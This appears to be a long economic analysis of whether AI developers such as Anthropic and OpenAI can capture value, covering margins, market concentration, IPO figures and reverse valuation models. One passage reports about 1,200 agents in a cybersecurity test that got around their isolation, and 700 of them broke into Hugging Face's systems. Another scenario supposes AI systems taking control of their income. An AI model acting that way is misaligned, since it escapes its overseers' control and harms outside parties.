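Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. By Kahn's growth figures, its revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only about 2.4 times as high, so that cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15 cents. Competition had not forced Anthropic to pass the whole gain on to its customers, though a change in how it divides computing between customers and research could explain part of the drop.

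Three things could protect such margins. The first is the cost of entry. Few organisations can afford the data, computing and staff that a frontier model requires. Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models in both April and December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers kept growing. Developers who now publish their weights may stop if they catch up with the leaders.

Scarce computing also helps AI companies keep more of the value, because a company that can't serve every customer has little reason to cut its prices. But scarcity also lets its suppliers raise their prices. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, and the ratio of its revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra.

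Customer habits are the third protection, but the evidence for it is mixed. In mid-2025 about half of the firms on Azure used more than one model, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work. A firm that has built its software and staff training around one model has reasons to stay, and Anthropic is adding to them by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

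So far those contracts cover little of Anthropic's business. At the end of June it had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months' sales at its third-quarter pace. Most of its other business customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it may have to lower its token prices. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to OpenAI's stronger new model and complaints about several of Anthropic's. This suggests that customers respond quickly when a rival's model improves. A company that pulled far ahead of all its rivals could charge much more.

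### Who else gets paid

In David Teece's theory, an inventor keeps most of the profit if the invention is hard to copy. If others can copy it, the profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets, such as the sales networks and service staff that customers need along with the invention. Teece's main example was the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s. American competitors such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, copied the machine, and EMI left the business within a decade.

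AI models are fairly easy to imitate. A smaller model can learn from a larger one's answers, and open-weight developers are only months behind the leaders. This favors the owners of complementary assets, such as cloud companies. Peterson notes that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy AI on the same bill as their other computing. The marketplaces charged about 16% of those sales. At that rate, the fee on the $4 market report would be 64 cents, slightly more than the cost of running the model. The cloud companies also rent computers to Anthropic, and some of them, including Google, sell competing models.

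Suppliers of computing collect far more. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. It has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, and it owes much of this regardless of customer demand. If AI prices fell sharply, these suppliers could still enforce their contracts, and Anthropic's shareholders would absorb the loss.

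Some of the money goes to suppliers of chips, data centres and land. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a 20-year lease from TeraWulf of a Kentucky data centre campus with about 401 megawatts of power. It also describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees. Chip makers and data centre owners will probably lose some of this income as supply catches up with demand. Owners of land with a good power connection could keep theirs for longer, because such sites take a long time to develop.

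Application companies sit between the model and the customer. A company that sells AI to hospitals, for example, knows how to connect it to patient records, satisfies the regulators and deals with the doctors. It can buy the model from whichever developer is cheapest that month. In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis wrote that such applications were still "in their infancy" outside a few industries (quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*). It is therefore too early to say how much of the value application companies will take.

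A successful application company may also stop buying models altogether. The robot maker Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI because it needed models built for its own robots, while OpenAI had much broader interests. Peterson thinks this limits how much value model sellers can capture, because the customers for whom AI matters most have the strongest reason to develop their own.

Workers can also collect part of the gain, because spending shifts to the tasks people still do when other tasks can't easily replace them. For example, lawyers who must approve every AI-drafted contract could get more of the benefit than the company selling the AI.

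### Income beyond selling access

A company that charges by the token is paid for how much its model processes and generates, however valuable the result. AI companies are trying several ways to earn more.

In 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising, and within six weeks the pilot was bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year, about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue. Advertising could become important for a product with hundreds of millions of non-paying users, and it doesn't depend on replacing anyone's wages. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that Anthropic is not building an advertising network.

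Outcome pricing comes closest to the wage-based view of the market. Instead of charging $4 for tokens, the AI company might charge $30 for each market report the customer accepts. OpenAI's finance chief proposed this kind of pricing for scientific work in January 2026, along with licensing and agreements on intellectual property. But a competitor can buy the tokens for $4 and sell the same report for $10, so the seller captures more value through outcome pricing only if it offers something others can't, such as a guarantee against mistakes. The seller also pays for every failed attempt.

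OpenAI has also bought into companies that use AI. It announced a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced majority ownership of the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that installs AI for customers. If customers keep most of the benefit of AI, owning part of the customer is one way for OpenAI to get a share of it. But OpenAI has to split the returns with other investors. Axios reported that the Deployment Company's outside investors have a minimum return of 17.5%, which would come before OpenAI's own profit.

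Service businesses also earn thin margins compared with software. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion in free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what Peterson calculates either AI company would eventually need each year. Unless AI makes such work far more profitable, owning even a very large consultancy would add little toward that amount.

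AI companies could earn much more from discoveries. A successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year under patent, and an AI company that held royalties on it would keep earning even if token prices collapsed. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share.

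Anthropic has gone further by buying a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, reportedly for $400 million. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, develops its own drugs. Ownership brings the costs of laboratories, clinical trials and regulatory approval. An investor who counts on these royalties is therefore valuing a drug company, with its failures and delays, as well as a company that sells tokens.

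## Could a few AI companies come to produce most of the economy's output?

Price competition leaves AI companies with a small part of the value they create, but a company whose AI was far better than everyone else's could escape it. In the strongest version of this argument, such a company goes on to take over much of the economy:

1. One company develops better AI than its rivals.
2. It uses that AI to speed up its own research.
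3. Its lead grows, because its rivals are doing research with weaker AI.
4. It stops selling its best models and uses them to run businesses, which outcompete firms that rely on people or weaker AI.
5. It spends the profits on more computing and machinery, and enters more industries.

A company that got this far would sell the market reports, the software and eventually the cars itself, and collect the full price of each, so it would no longer depend on token prices. Any of these steps could fail, and some would take far longer than others.

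### Would a lead grow?

For now, rivals follow the leaders closely. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

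The gap is wider for some skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint American and British test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in such skills at six to seven months. Comparisons like these mostly cover released models, so they would understate the lead of a company that kept its best model to itself.

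Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, need not make a lead last longer. If each company's pace depends only on how good its own AI is, a follower four months behind the leader goes through the same stages at the same speed and stays four months behind. But those four months contain more progress. If everyone's AI improved 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as a lead of nearly eight months did before. If research ran ten times as fast, it would contain as much as a lead of more than three years did.

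The leading company's lead, measured in months, can grow only if it has an advantage that followers can't gain by waiting, such as more computing power. Followers can narrow the lead by imitating the leader's models and hiring its staff. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that a leading company could pull steadily further ahead and dominate the market if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

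Korinek and Vipra describe a second force towards monopoly, the rising cost of developing models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion a year to develop, and customers pay AI companies a total of $60 billion more than it costs to serve them. The market can support six companies. If development costs triple while that $60 billion doubles, it can support four, and after another such year fewer than three. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing to train the leading models had been roughly tripling each year. But frontier AI companies' revenue has grown even faster since then, so the market may now have room for more companies. New companies with enough money can also catch up quickly. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

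Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company's lead is growing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up its work. But it withheld much of METR's best evidence in November.

### Using the best models instead of selling them

Bayesian Investor (2025), a blogger, expects AI companies to become something like start-up incubators, keeping their most powerful models private and using them as employees of the companies they create. The earlier example of the $4 market report shows why they might want to. The AI company kept $3.40 per report after the cost of running the model, but it would keep $79.40 if it alone had such a model and sold the finished report for $80. Before paying for salespeople and mistakes, it would need to win only about 4% of the reports it now helps customers write to make more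 money than it does now.

A company without rivals could also charge $80 for the tokens behind the report, but it would then have to charge the same rate for the tokens behind a recipe or a joke. Selling the finished work instead lets it charge according to what the work is worth.

The extra profit disappears once a rival has an equally good model and sells access to it for $4, so the company must use its lead to gain something lasting, such as long contracts or factories. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that companies with a narrow lead, like OpenAI and Anthropic, have the most reason to hold back their best models and build products that rivals can't yet match. It counts as many as seven competitors at the frontier. OpenAI's Sam Altman has disavowed the idea, saying that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing". Holding back models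 would also cost both companies much of the token revenue that pays for their computing.

AI companies have already refused to serve particular customers. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf, which was discussing a sale to OpenAI, while promoting its own coding product to Windsurf's customers. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to Shisa AI, a company that develops AI models. A refusal like this seriously harms the customer only if no other model is nearly as good.

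Running a business also takes knowledge that AI companies don't have. The hedge fund Bridgewater tested the best available models on document analysis that its investors consider trivial. According to Shisa AI, the models scored around 50% on their own and less than 80% with instructions from Bridgewater's experts, because the experts couldn't write down everything that went into their judgement. An AI company could hire such experts or buy their firms, but it would have to pay for what they know.

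Some businesses also take years to build, however good the AI is. Four months is long enough to launch an app, but not to build a car factory, take a drug through clinical trials or get a licence to run a hospital. A company with a four-month lead would therefore find it easiest to take over work it can deliver online, such as software or advertising.

### How large can one firm become?

Large organisations are hard to run, which is one reason why a single firm doesn't employ everyone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how AI could change this. All three work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They distinguish competence, which is how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers build on what others do. The workers can be people or copies of an AI. In their worked example, a firm with m workers produces

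Output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L is the firm's competence, c is its average coordination score, and φ, set at 1.75, measures the gains from dividing up the work. Those gains rise quickly at first and then level off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose details when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when the firm has φ/(1 − c) − 1 workers.

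| Coordination score (c) | Most productive number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An AI that gets better at tasks makes firms more productive, and firms may shrink as managers do more with AI agents, but its coordination score doesn't change. Once that score passes 1, a larger AI firm always produces more per agent than a smaller one, so in a large enough market nearly all production moves to one firm. Imas and colleagues warn that this could happen suddenly, after an improvement in coordination too small to show up in any test.

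If coordination keeps improving, the giant firm shrinks again in number of agents, though not necessarily in market share. Customers will buy only so much, even at lower prices, so a firm that already supplies the whole market needs fewer agents as each one produces more.

Today's AI is well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite measurements in which doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40% to 60%, though these measurements leave out the benefit of finishing sooner. In other tests, teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although the testers had meant to keep them apart, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks, but it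 also shows that hundreds of agents can act together without anyone organising them.

The giant firm in the model makes no profit because Imas and colleagues assume that any firm can rent the same AI at the cost of its computing. If the giant charged more than its costs, competitors would replace it. To make its shareholders rich, a dominant company would need AI that nobody else could rent. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such a firm from forming. The general version of their model has only one product, so it can't show whether the same company would dominate both insurance and steel.

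### Who owns the machines?

A company that automated all thinking would still need machines to carry out its plans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* divides production into cognitive work, which people or AI software can do, and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. Neither is much use without the other. In the table, which uses invented numbers, physical capital starts with 40% of income, its elasticity of substitution with cognitive work is 0.5, and the amounts of machinery and human work stay fixed.

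| AI's cognitive work compared with people's | Output | People's share of income | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Equal | 1.4 | 21% | 21% | 57% |
| Twice as much | 1.7 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| 10 times as much | 2.2 | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| 100 times as much | 2.5 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

AI software's share rises to a little over a fifth and then shrinks to almost nothing. More machinery, or AI that could operate equipment built for people, would delay the fall. A company that only licensed its models would end up with this shrinking share, while the owners of the computers and robots would receive the growing one.

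Buying enough capital would take years, even at an extraordinary pace. If a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, producing half of America's $32.5 trillion GDP takes about $32.5 trillion of capital. Suppose a company invested $200 billion in its first year, which is the annual revenue Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by 2030, and doubled its investment every year. Its total investment would reach $32.5 trillion in the eighth year, not counting the cost of replacing anything that wore out. Borrowing and leasing would be faster, but lenders and landlords would take part of the profit.

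The company would also need suppliers willing to sell to it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Google and SpaceX, which supply Anthropic with computing power, could raise their prices or keep the chips for themselves if they saw their customer taking over the economy.

Rivals also need chips. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had too little computing power to serve more subscribers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's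 growth. They report that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. If a leading company stopped selling its best model, many of its customers would move to services like Fireworks.

Wealth could become concentrated even if no single AI company dominated. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that if full automation gives nearly all income to the owners of capital, those who start richest and save most will keep pulling ahead, because their saving will no longer push up wages. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US scores 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Trammell and Patel think the income figure could reach about 0.95. The highest income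 figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

A dominant company is neither necessary nor sufficient for high income inequality. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this adds very little to it because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. They worry more about who can invest. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, so ordinary savers often can't buy into young companies during their fastest growth. If Trammell and Patel are right, an investor who expects full automation should want to own productive capital in general, but their argument gives no special reason to pay a high price for one AI company.

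In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that such scenarios involve several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters a great deal for AI because if a chip lasts five years, its owner must spend a fifth of its price each year just to keep the same capacity. Capital's share of income therefore overstates what owners can take out.

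### What governments could do

A government would have strong reasons to limit a company that earned a large part of national income, and several ways to do it. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring the leading AI companies to give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools and to share research results. If AI becomes as essential as electricity, they think governments could borrow rules from the regulation of public utilities, such as a ban on favouring some customers over others. In July 2024, American, British and EU competition authorities issued a non-binding joint statement that raised concerns about concentrated control of AI's inputs.

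*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also surveys ways for the public to share in the profits.

| Policy | How it works | Effect on a dominant company's shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | The state taxes the use of AI models | Lowers profit at first, but matters less as AI software's share of income falls |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | The state taxes the income that capital earns | Takes part of the share of income that keeps growing |
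| Compute and robot permits | Governments cap total production and auction the right to build | Makes expansion slower and more expensive |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital | Reduces existing owners' share of future profits |

Most countries already tax capital income in some form. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats the other three measures as proposals, as of September 2026, and notes that no country has permanently introduced a universal basic income, which some of these measures would fund. The permit scheme comes from the AI Futures Project, which wants countries to confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. One version of universal basic capital, published in 2025, would make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund. Companies could avoid many of these measures by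 moving abroad, so most would work better if countries acted together. Basing firms' contributions on their domestic sales would give them less reason to move.

Shareholders could also lose their companies if AI disappointed. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. One reason it gives is that a new model loses its value within months.

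Security controls could help or hurt the leading AI companies. A government that regarded a model's hacking ability as a weapon could forbid its developer to sell the model. It could also ban open-weight models with similar abilities, which would remove the leaders' cheapest rivals. According to Krywko, Dean Ball has argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Ball is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which would benefit from a ban on them.

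Governments might also act too late. Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration among AI companies could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power", and a company that ran much of the economy could resist taxes and regulation. According to Axios, Anthropic's research agenda includes how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Shareholders could lose out even if governments did nothing. In one scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, AI systems control the income they generate, because managers hand over authority or because the systems take it, and people receive none of the extra growth.

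An investor who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the government would take three quarters of a dominant company's profits should cut the profits expected from dominance by a quarter. That chance probably rises with the company's share of the economy, so the cut should be larger in scenarios where the share is larger.

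## What revenue do current valuations require, and how close are the companies to it?

An investor can judge a share price by working out how much revenue would justify it and comparing that with the company's current revenue. This doesn't require deciding whether one AI company could dominate the economy. Anyone has been able to make this comparison for Anthropic since October 2026, using its S-1. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so its investors still depend on company announcements and leaked documents.

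### Anthropic's sales and losses

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $197 million to about $17 billion in seven quarters, according to capefearadvisors. The table's revenue figure for the first quarter of 2025 is the first half's $1.16 billion minus the $787 million that Barchart's *Anthropic's IPO* gives for the second quarter.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
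| First quarter of 2025 | 0.4 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.8 |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2025 together | 3.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. The number of businesses paying it over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Five customers still accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

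Anthropic's operating losses shrank as sales grew. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it lost $693 million, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, and in the third quarter it lost another $567 million. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes charitable donations and share-based pay. By that measure it made $1.6 billion in the half-year, and its margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it gives them part of the company, so the adjusted figure overstates what shareholders get.

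The net loss is far larger but much less informative. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. If a lender put in $1 billion for a right to shares now worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss even though it has paid out nothing. The charge therefore grows as the company does better. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because the lenders end up owning part of the company, but the charge is unrelated to whether customers pay more than Claude costs to run.

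Tangermann (2026) cites a $42 billion loss in 2025 as a sign that Anthropic's expenses vastly outweigh its revenue in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, but according to Peterson, roughly $34 billion of that loss was a non-cash charge related to financing. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* that the net loss for the first nine months of 2026 reached $104 billion.

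In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. It spent $482 million on equipment, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, or 21% of revenue. Its equipment spending was low because it rents most of its computing, and it has committed to renting much more.

Estimates of these promises differ. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) puts them at $795 billion over ten years, of which Anthropic broadly cannot cancel $516 billion. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion and calls 70% of that, or $441 billion, non-cancellable. A draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave a total of at least $518 billion, about 80% of it non-cancellable. These figures put the part Anthropic can't cancel between about $410 billion and $520 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $680 billion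 over ten years, which wouldn't cover the $795 billion total even before paying employees. The contracts make sense only if sales keep growing fast. If they don't, Anthropic has roughly $200 billion to draw on, from the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before the IPO and the $81 billion the IPO raised.

### OpenAI's sales and losses

OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. By August its annual run rate was above $40 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). Fortune warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may calculate run rate differently.

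Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that in 2025 OpenAI lost at least $1.60 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic $1.76. Relative to revenue, those losses were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. Anthropic's loss has since fallen to a few cents per dollar of revenue, but OpenAI expects to keep losing money for years. In a private presentation described by the *Financial Times*, OpenAI projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, and that its revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030.

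Investors were nevertheless discussing a much higher price for OpenAI. Peterson cites Bloomberg reports that the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the talks were still going on in early October.

### What Anthropic's shares cost

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offering price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). By 3 December they had recovered to $122.14 during trading, which put the company's value near $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). They finished that day up 8.3%,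 a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). Together the two reports imply a closing price of about $121.

Reports of Anthropic's value at its IPO differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. ABC News valued it at $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave $1.3 trillion using almost the same share price. The difference comes from the number of shares counted, since ABC News' figures imply about 18 billion and Bhuiyan's about 13.4 billion. The larger number gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the offering price, which is why accounts of the IPO include both $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

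| Price per share | Value with 13.4 billion shares | Value with 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83, offering price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $97.17, first day's close | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $81.91, close on 24 November | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| About $121, close on 3 December | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The smaller count probably covers only existing shares, and the larger one probably adds shares that Anthropic has promised to its staff and lenders. If so, a valuation should use the larger count, because the staff and lenders will also have a claim on future cash. Subtracting the roughly $200 billion in cash that Anthropic holds leaves about $2 trillion as the price of the business itself.

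### Peterson's reverse valuation

Peterson's calculation, published on 8 October 2026, finds the revenue that a company would need in its tenth year. It uses the discounted cash flow formula, with each year's cash written as revenue times a margin:

λP = R₁m₁/(1 + r) + R₂m₂/(1 + r)² + … + R₁₀m₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the company's announced valuation. R is revenue in each year, which grows at a constant rate from today's run rate to the unknown R₁₀. The cash margin m is free cash flow as a fraction of revenue, and it rises in a straight line from −10% now to a mature level in year ten. r is the discount rate, and g is growth after year ten, which Peterson sets at 2%. The factor λ allows for a business that is worth less than its announced valuation, and q allows for doubts about the terminal value. Peterson sets both to 1 in his main calculation.

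His main case is strict, with a discount rate of 15% and a mature margin of 25%. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, would then need $1.47 trillion of revenue in year ten. Putting his inputs through the formula gives this path:

| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Cash margin | Free cash flow ($bn) | Value today ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | −6.5% | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 132 | 0.5% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 263 | 7.5% | 20 | 10 |
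| 8 | 738 | 18% | 133 | 43 |
| 10 | 1,469 | 25% | 367 | 91 |
| All ten years | | | | 253 |
| Everything after year ten | | | | 712 |
| **Total** | | | | **965** |

About three quarters of the value comes from after year ten, and nine tenths comes from year nine onwards. The first five years are worth about $9 billion in total, less than 1% of the price, so Anthropic's sales this year make little difference to the revenue required. Its third-quarter run rate of $68 billion is already slightly above the path's first-year revenue, but Peterson finds that doubling the starting revenue lowers the year-ten requirement by only 2% to 3%.

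The assumptions about the distant future matter far more. Peterson's lenient case uses a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin.

| Assumptions | OpenAI at $852bn: revenue needed in year ten ($bn) | Anthropic at $965bn ($bn) | Together ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 1,321 | 1,469 | 2,791 |
| 10% discount rate, 25% margin | 571 | 638 | 1,209 |
| 15% discount rate, 40% margin | 797 | 879 | 1,676 |
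| Lenient: 10% discount rate, 40% margin | 347 | 386 | 733 |
| Strict, with cash flow negative for five years | 1,440 | 1,634 | 3,074 |
| Strict, with half the terminal value | 2,168 | 2,389 | 4,557 |

The same two valuations can require combined yearly revenue of $733 billion or $2.79 trillion, depending on assumptions such as the discount rate and cash margin, and neither case is absurd. A 10% discount rate is about the return investors expect from ordinary large companies, so it is generous to firms with fierce competition and a history of losses. For comparison with the assumed margins, Peterson cites ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription and turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash, and the consulting firm Accenture, which turned 15.6% into cash. Those figures drop to 19.7% and 12.6% if pay in shares counts as a cost. A 40% margin would therefore be higher than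 a successful software company achieves, and an AI company would have to reach it while still paying to train new models.

Delaying profits raises the required revenue less than one might expect, but only because Peterson assumes fairly small losses. His strict path has OpenAI generating a net $14.6 billion over its first five years. When he replaces that with the $278 billion deficit from the leaked presentation, OpenAI's required revenue rises to $1.63 trillion in the strict case and from $347 billion to $443 billion in the lenient one.

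### Whether customers would spend that much

Peterson next asks what customers would have to spend on AI. He considers worldwide spending on AI software and services of $2 trillion, $5 trillion or $10 trillion in 2036. These totals count only what final customers pay, including for work that AI completes by itself. They are assumptions rather than forecasts, but even the smallest exceeds the $1.5 trillion now spent on enterprise software outside China.

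OpenAI and Anthropic's joint revenue is customers' total spending multiplied by the share that reaches model makers, then by the two companies' share of that. If 40% of spending reached model makers and these two took 60% of that, they would collect 24% of the total. The table gives the percentage they would need. It includes Peterson's second pair of prices, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which is much closer to what investors are paying now.

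| Valuations and assumptions | Joint revenue needed | Share of $2tn | Share of $5tn | Share of $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $852bn and $965bn, strict | $2.79tn | 140% | 56% | 28% |
| $852bn and $965bn, lenient | $0.73tn | 37% | 15% | 7% |
| $1.43tn and $2tn, strict | $5.37tn | 269% | 107% | 54% |
| $1.43tn and $2tn, lenient | $1.41tn | 71% | 28% | 14% |

Where the required share is above 100%, the spending couldn't support the prices even if all of it went to the two companies. Even 56% of $5 trillion looks very hard to reach, because cloud providers, application companies, Google and the firms that run open-weight models will all take some of the spending. In the lenient case, the companies need 15% at the spring prices and 28% at the newer ones, which is demanding but possible.

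They could raise their share by doing finished work for customers themselves, but that would lower their margin, so an investor can't assume both the highest share and the highest margin.

Subscriptions would supply only a small part of the revenue OpenAI needs. In February it had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million business users. Peterson supposes that these grow to 200 million and 100 million, which would bring in $52.8 billion a year at his assumed prices. Developers and businesses paying by the token would have to supply the other $295 billion in the lenient case, or $1.27 trillion in the strict one. Computing capacity is less of an obstacle in the near term. If OpenAI's planned data centres open on time and each earns as much per unit of power as in 2025, Peterson estimates that they could support revenue of about $100 billion a year by the end of 2028. That is ahead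 of the strict path, but it assumes there are enough customers.

In Peterson's formula, the required revenue rises roughly in line with the share price. Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's shares went from a low of $75.61 to a high of at least $122. On his strict assumptions, that rise added more than $1 trillion to the revenue Anthropic would need in 2036.

### Bernstein and Cummings' $519 billion

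Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings think AI is a bubble. They estimate that Anthropic would need $519 billion of yearly revenue by 2031 to justify its valuation, which they put at $1.5 to $2 trillion shortly before the IPO. Their method is simpler than Peterson's. They assume that the market value grows by 10% a year until 2031, so that shareholders earn a normal return. They divide the 2031 value by 21.3, the ratio of price to expected profit for technology companies in the S&P 500, to get the profit Anthropic would need. They then assume that it keeps 23.7% of revenue as profit, which is a 30% operating margin after 21% tax.

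Applied to $2 trillion, these steps give a different number:

1. $2,000 billion × 1.1⁵ = $3,221 billion of market value in 2031
2. $3,221 billion ÷ 21.3 = $151 billion of profit
3. $151 billion ÷ 0.237 = $638 billion of revenue

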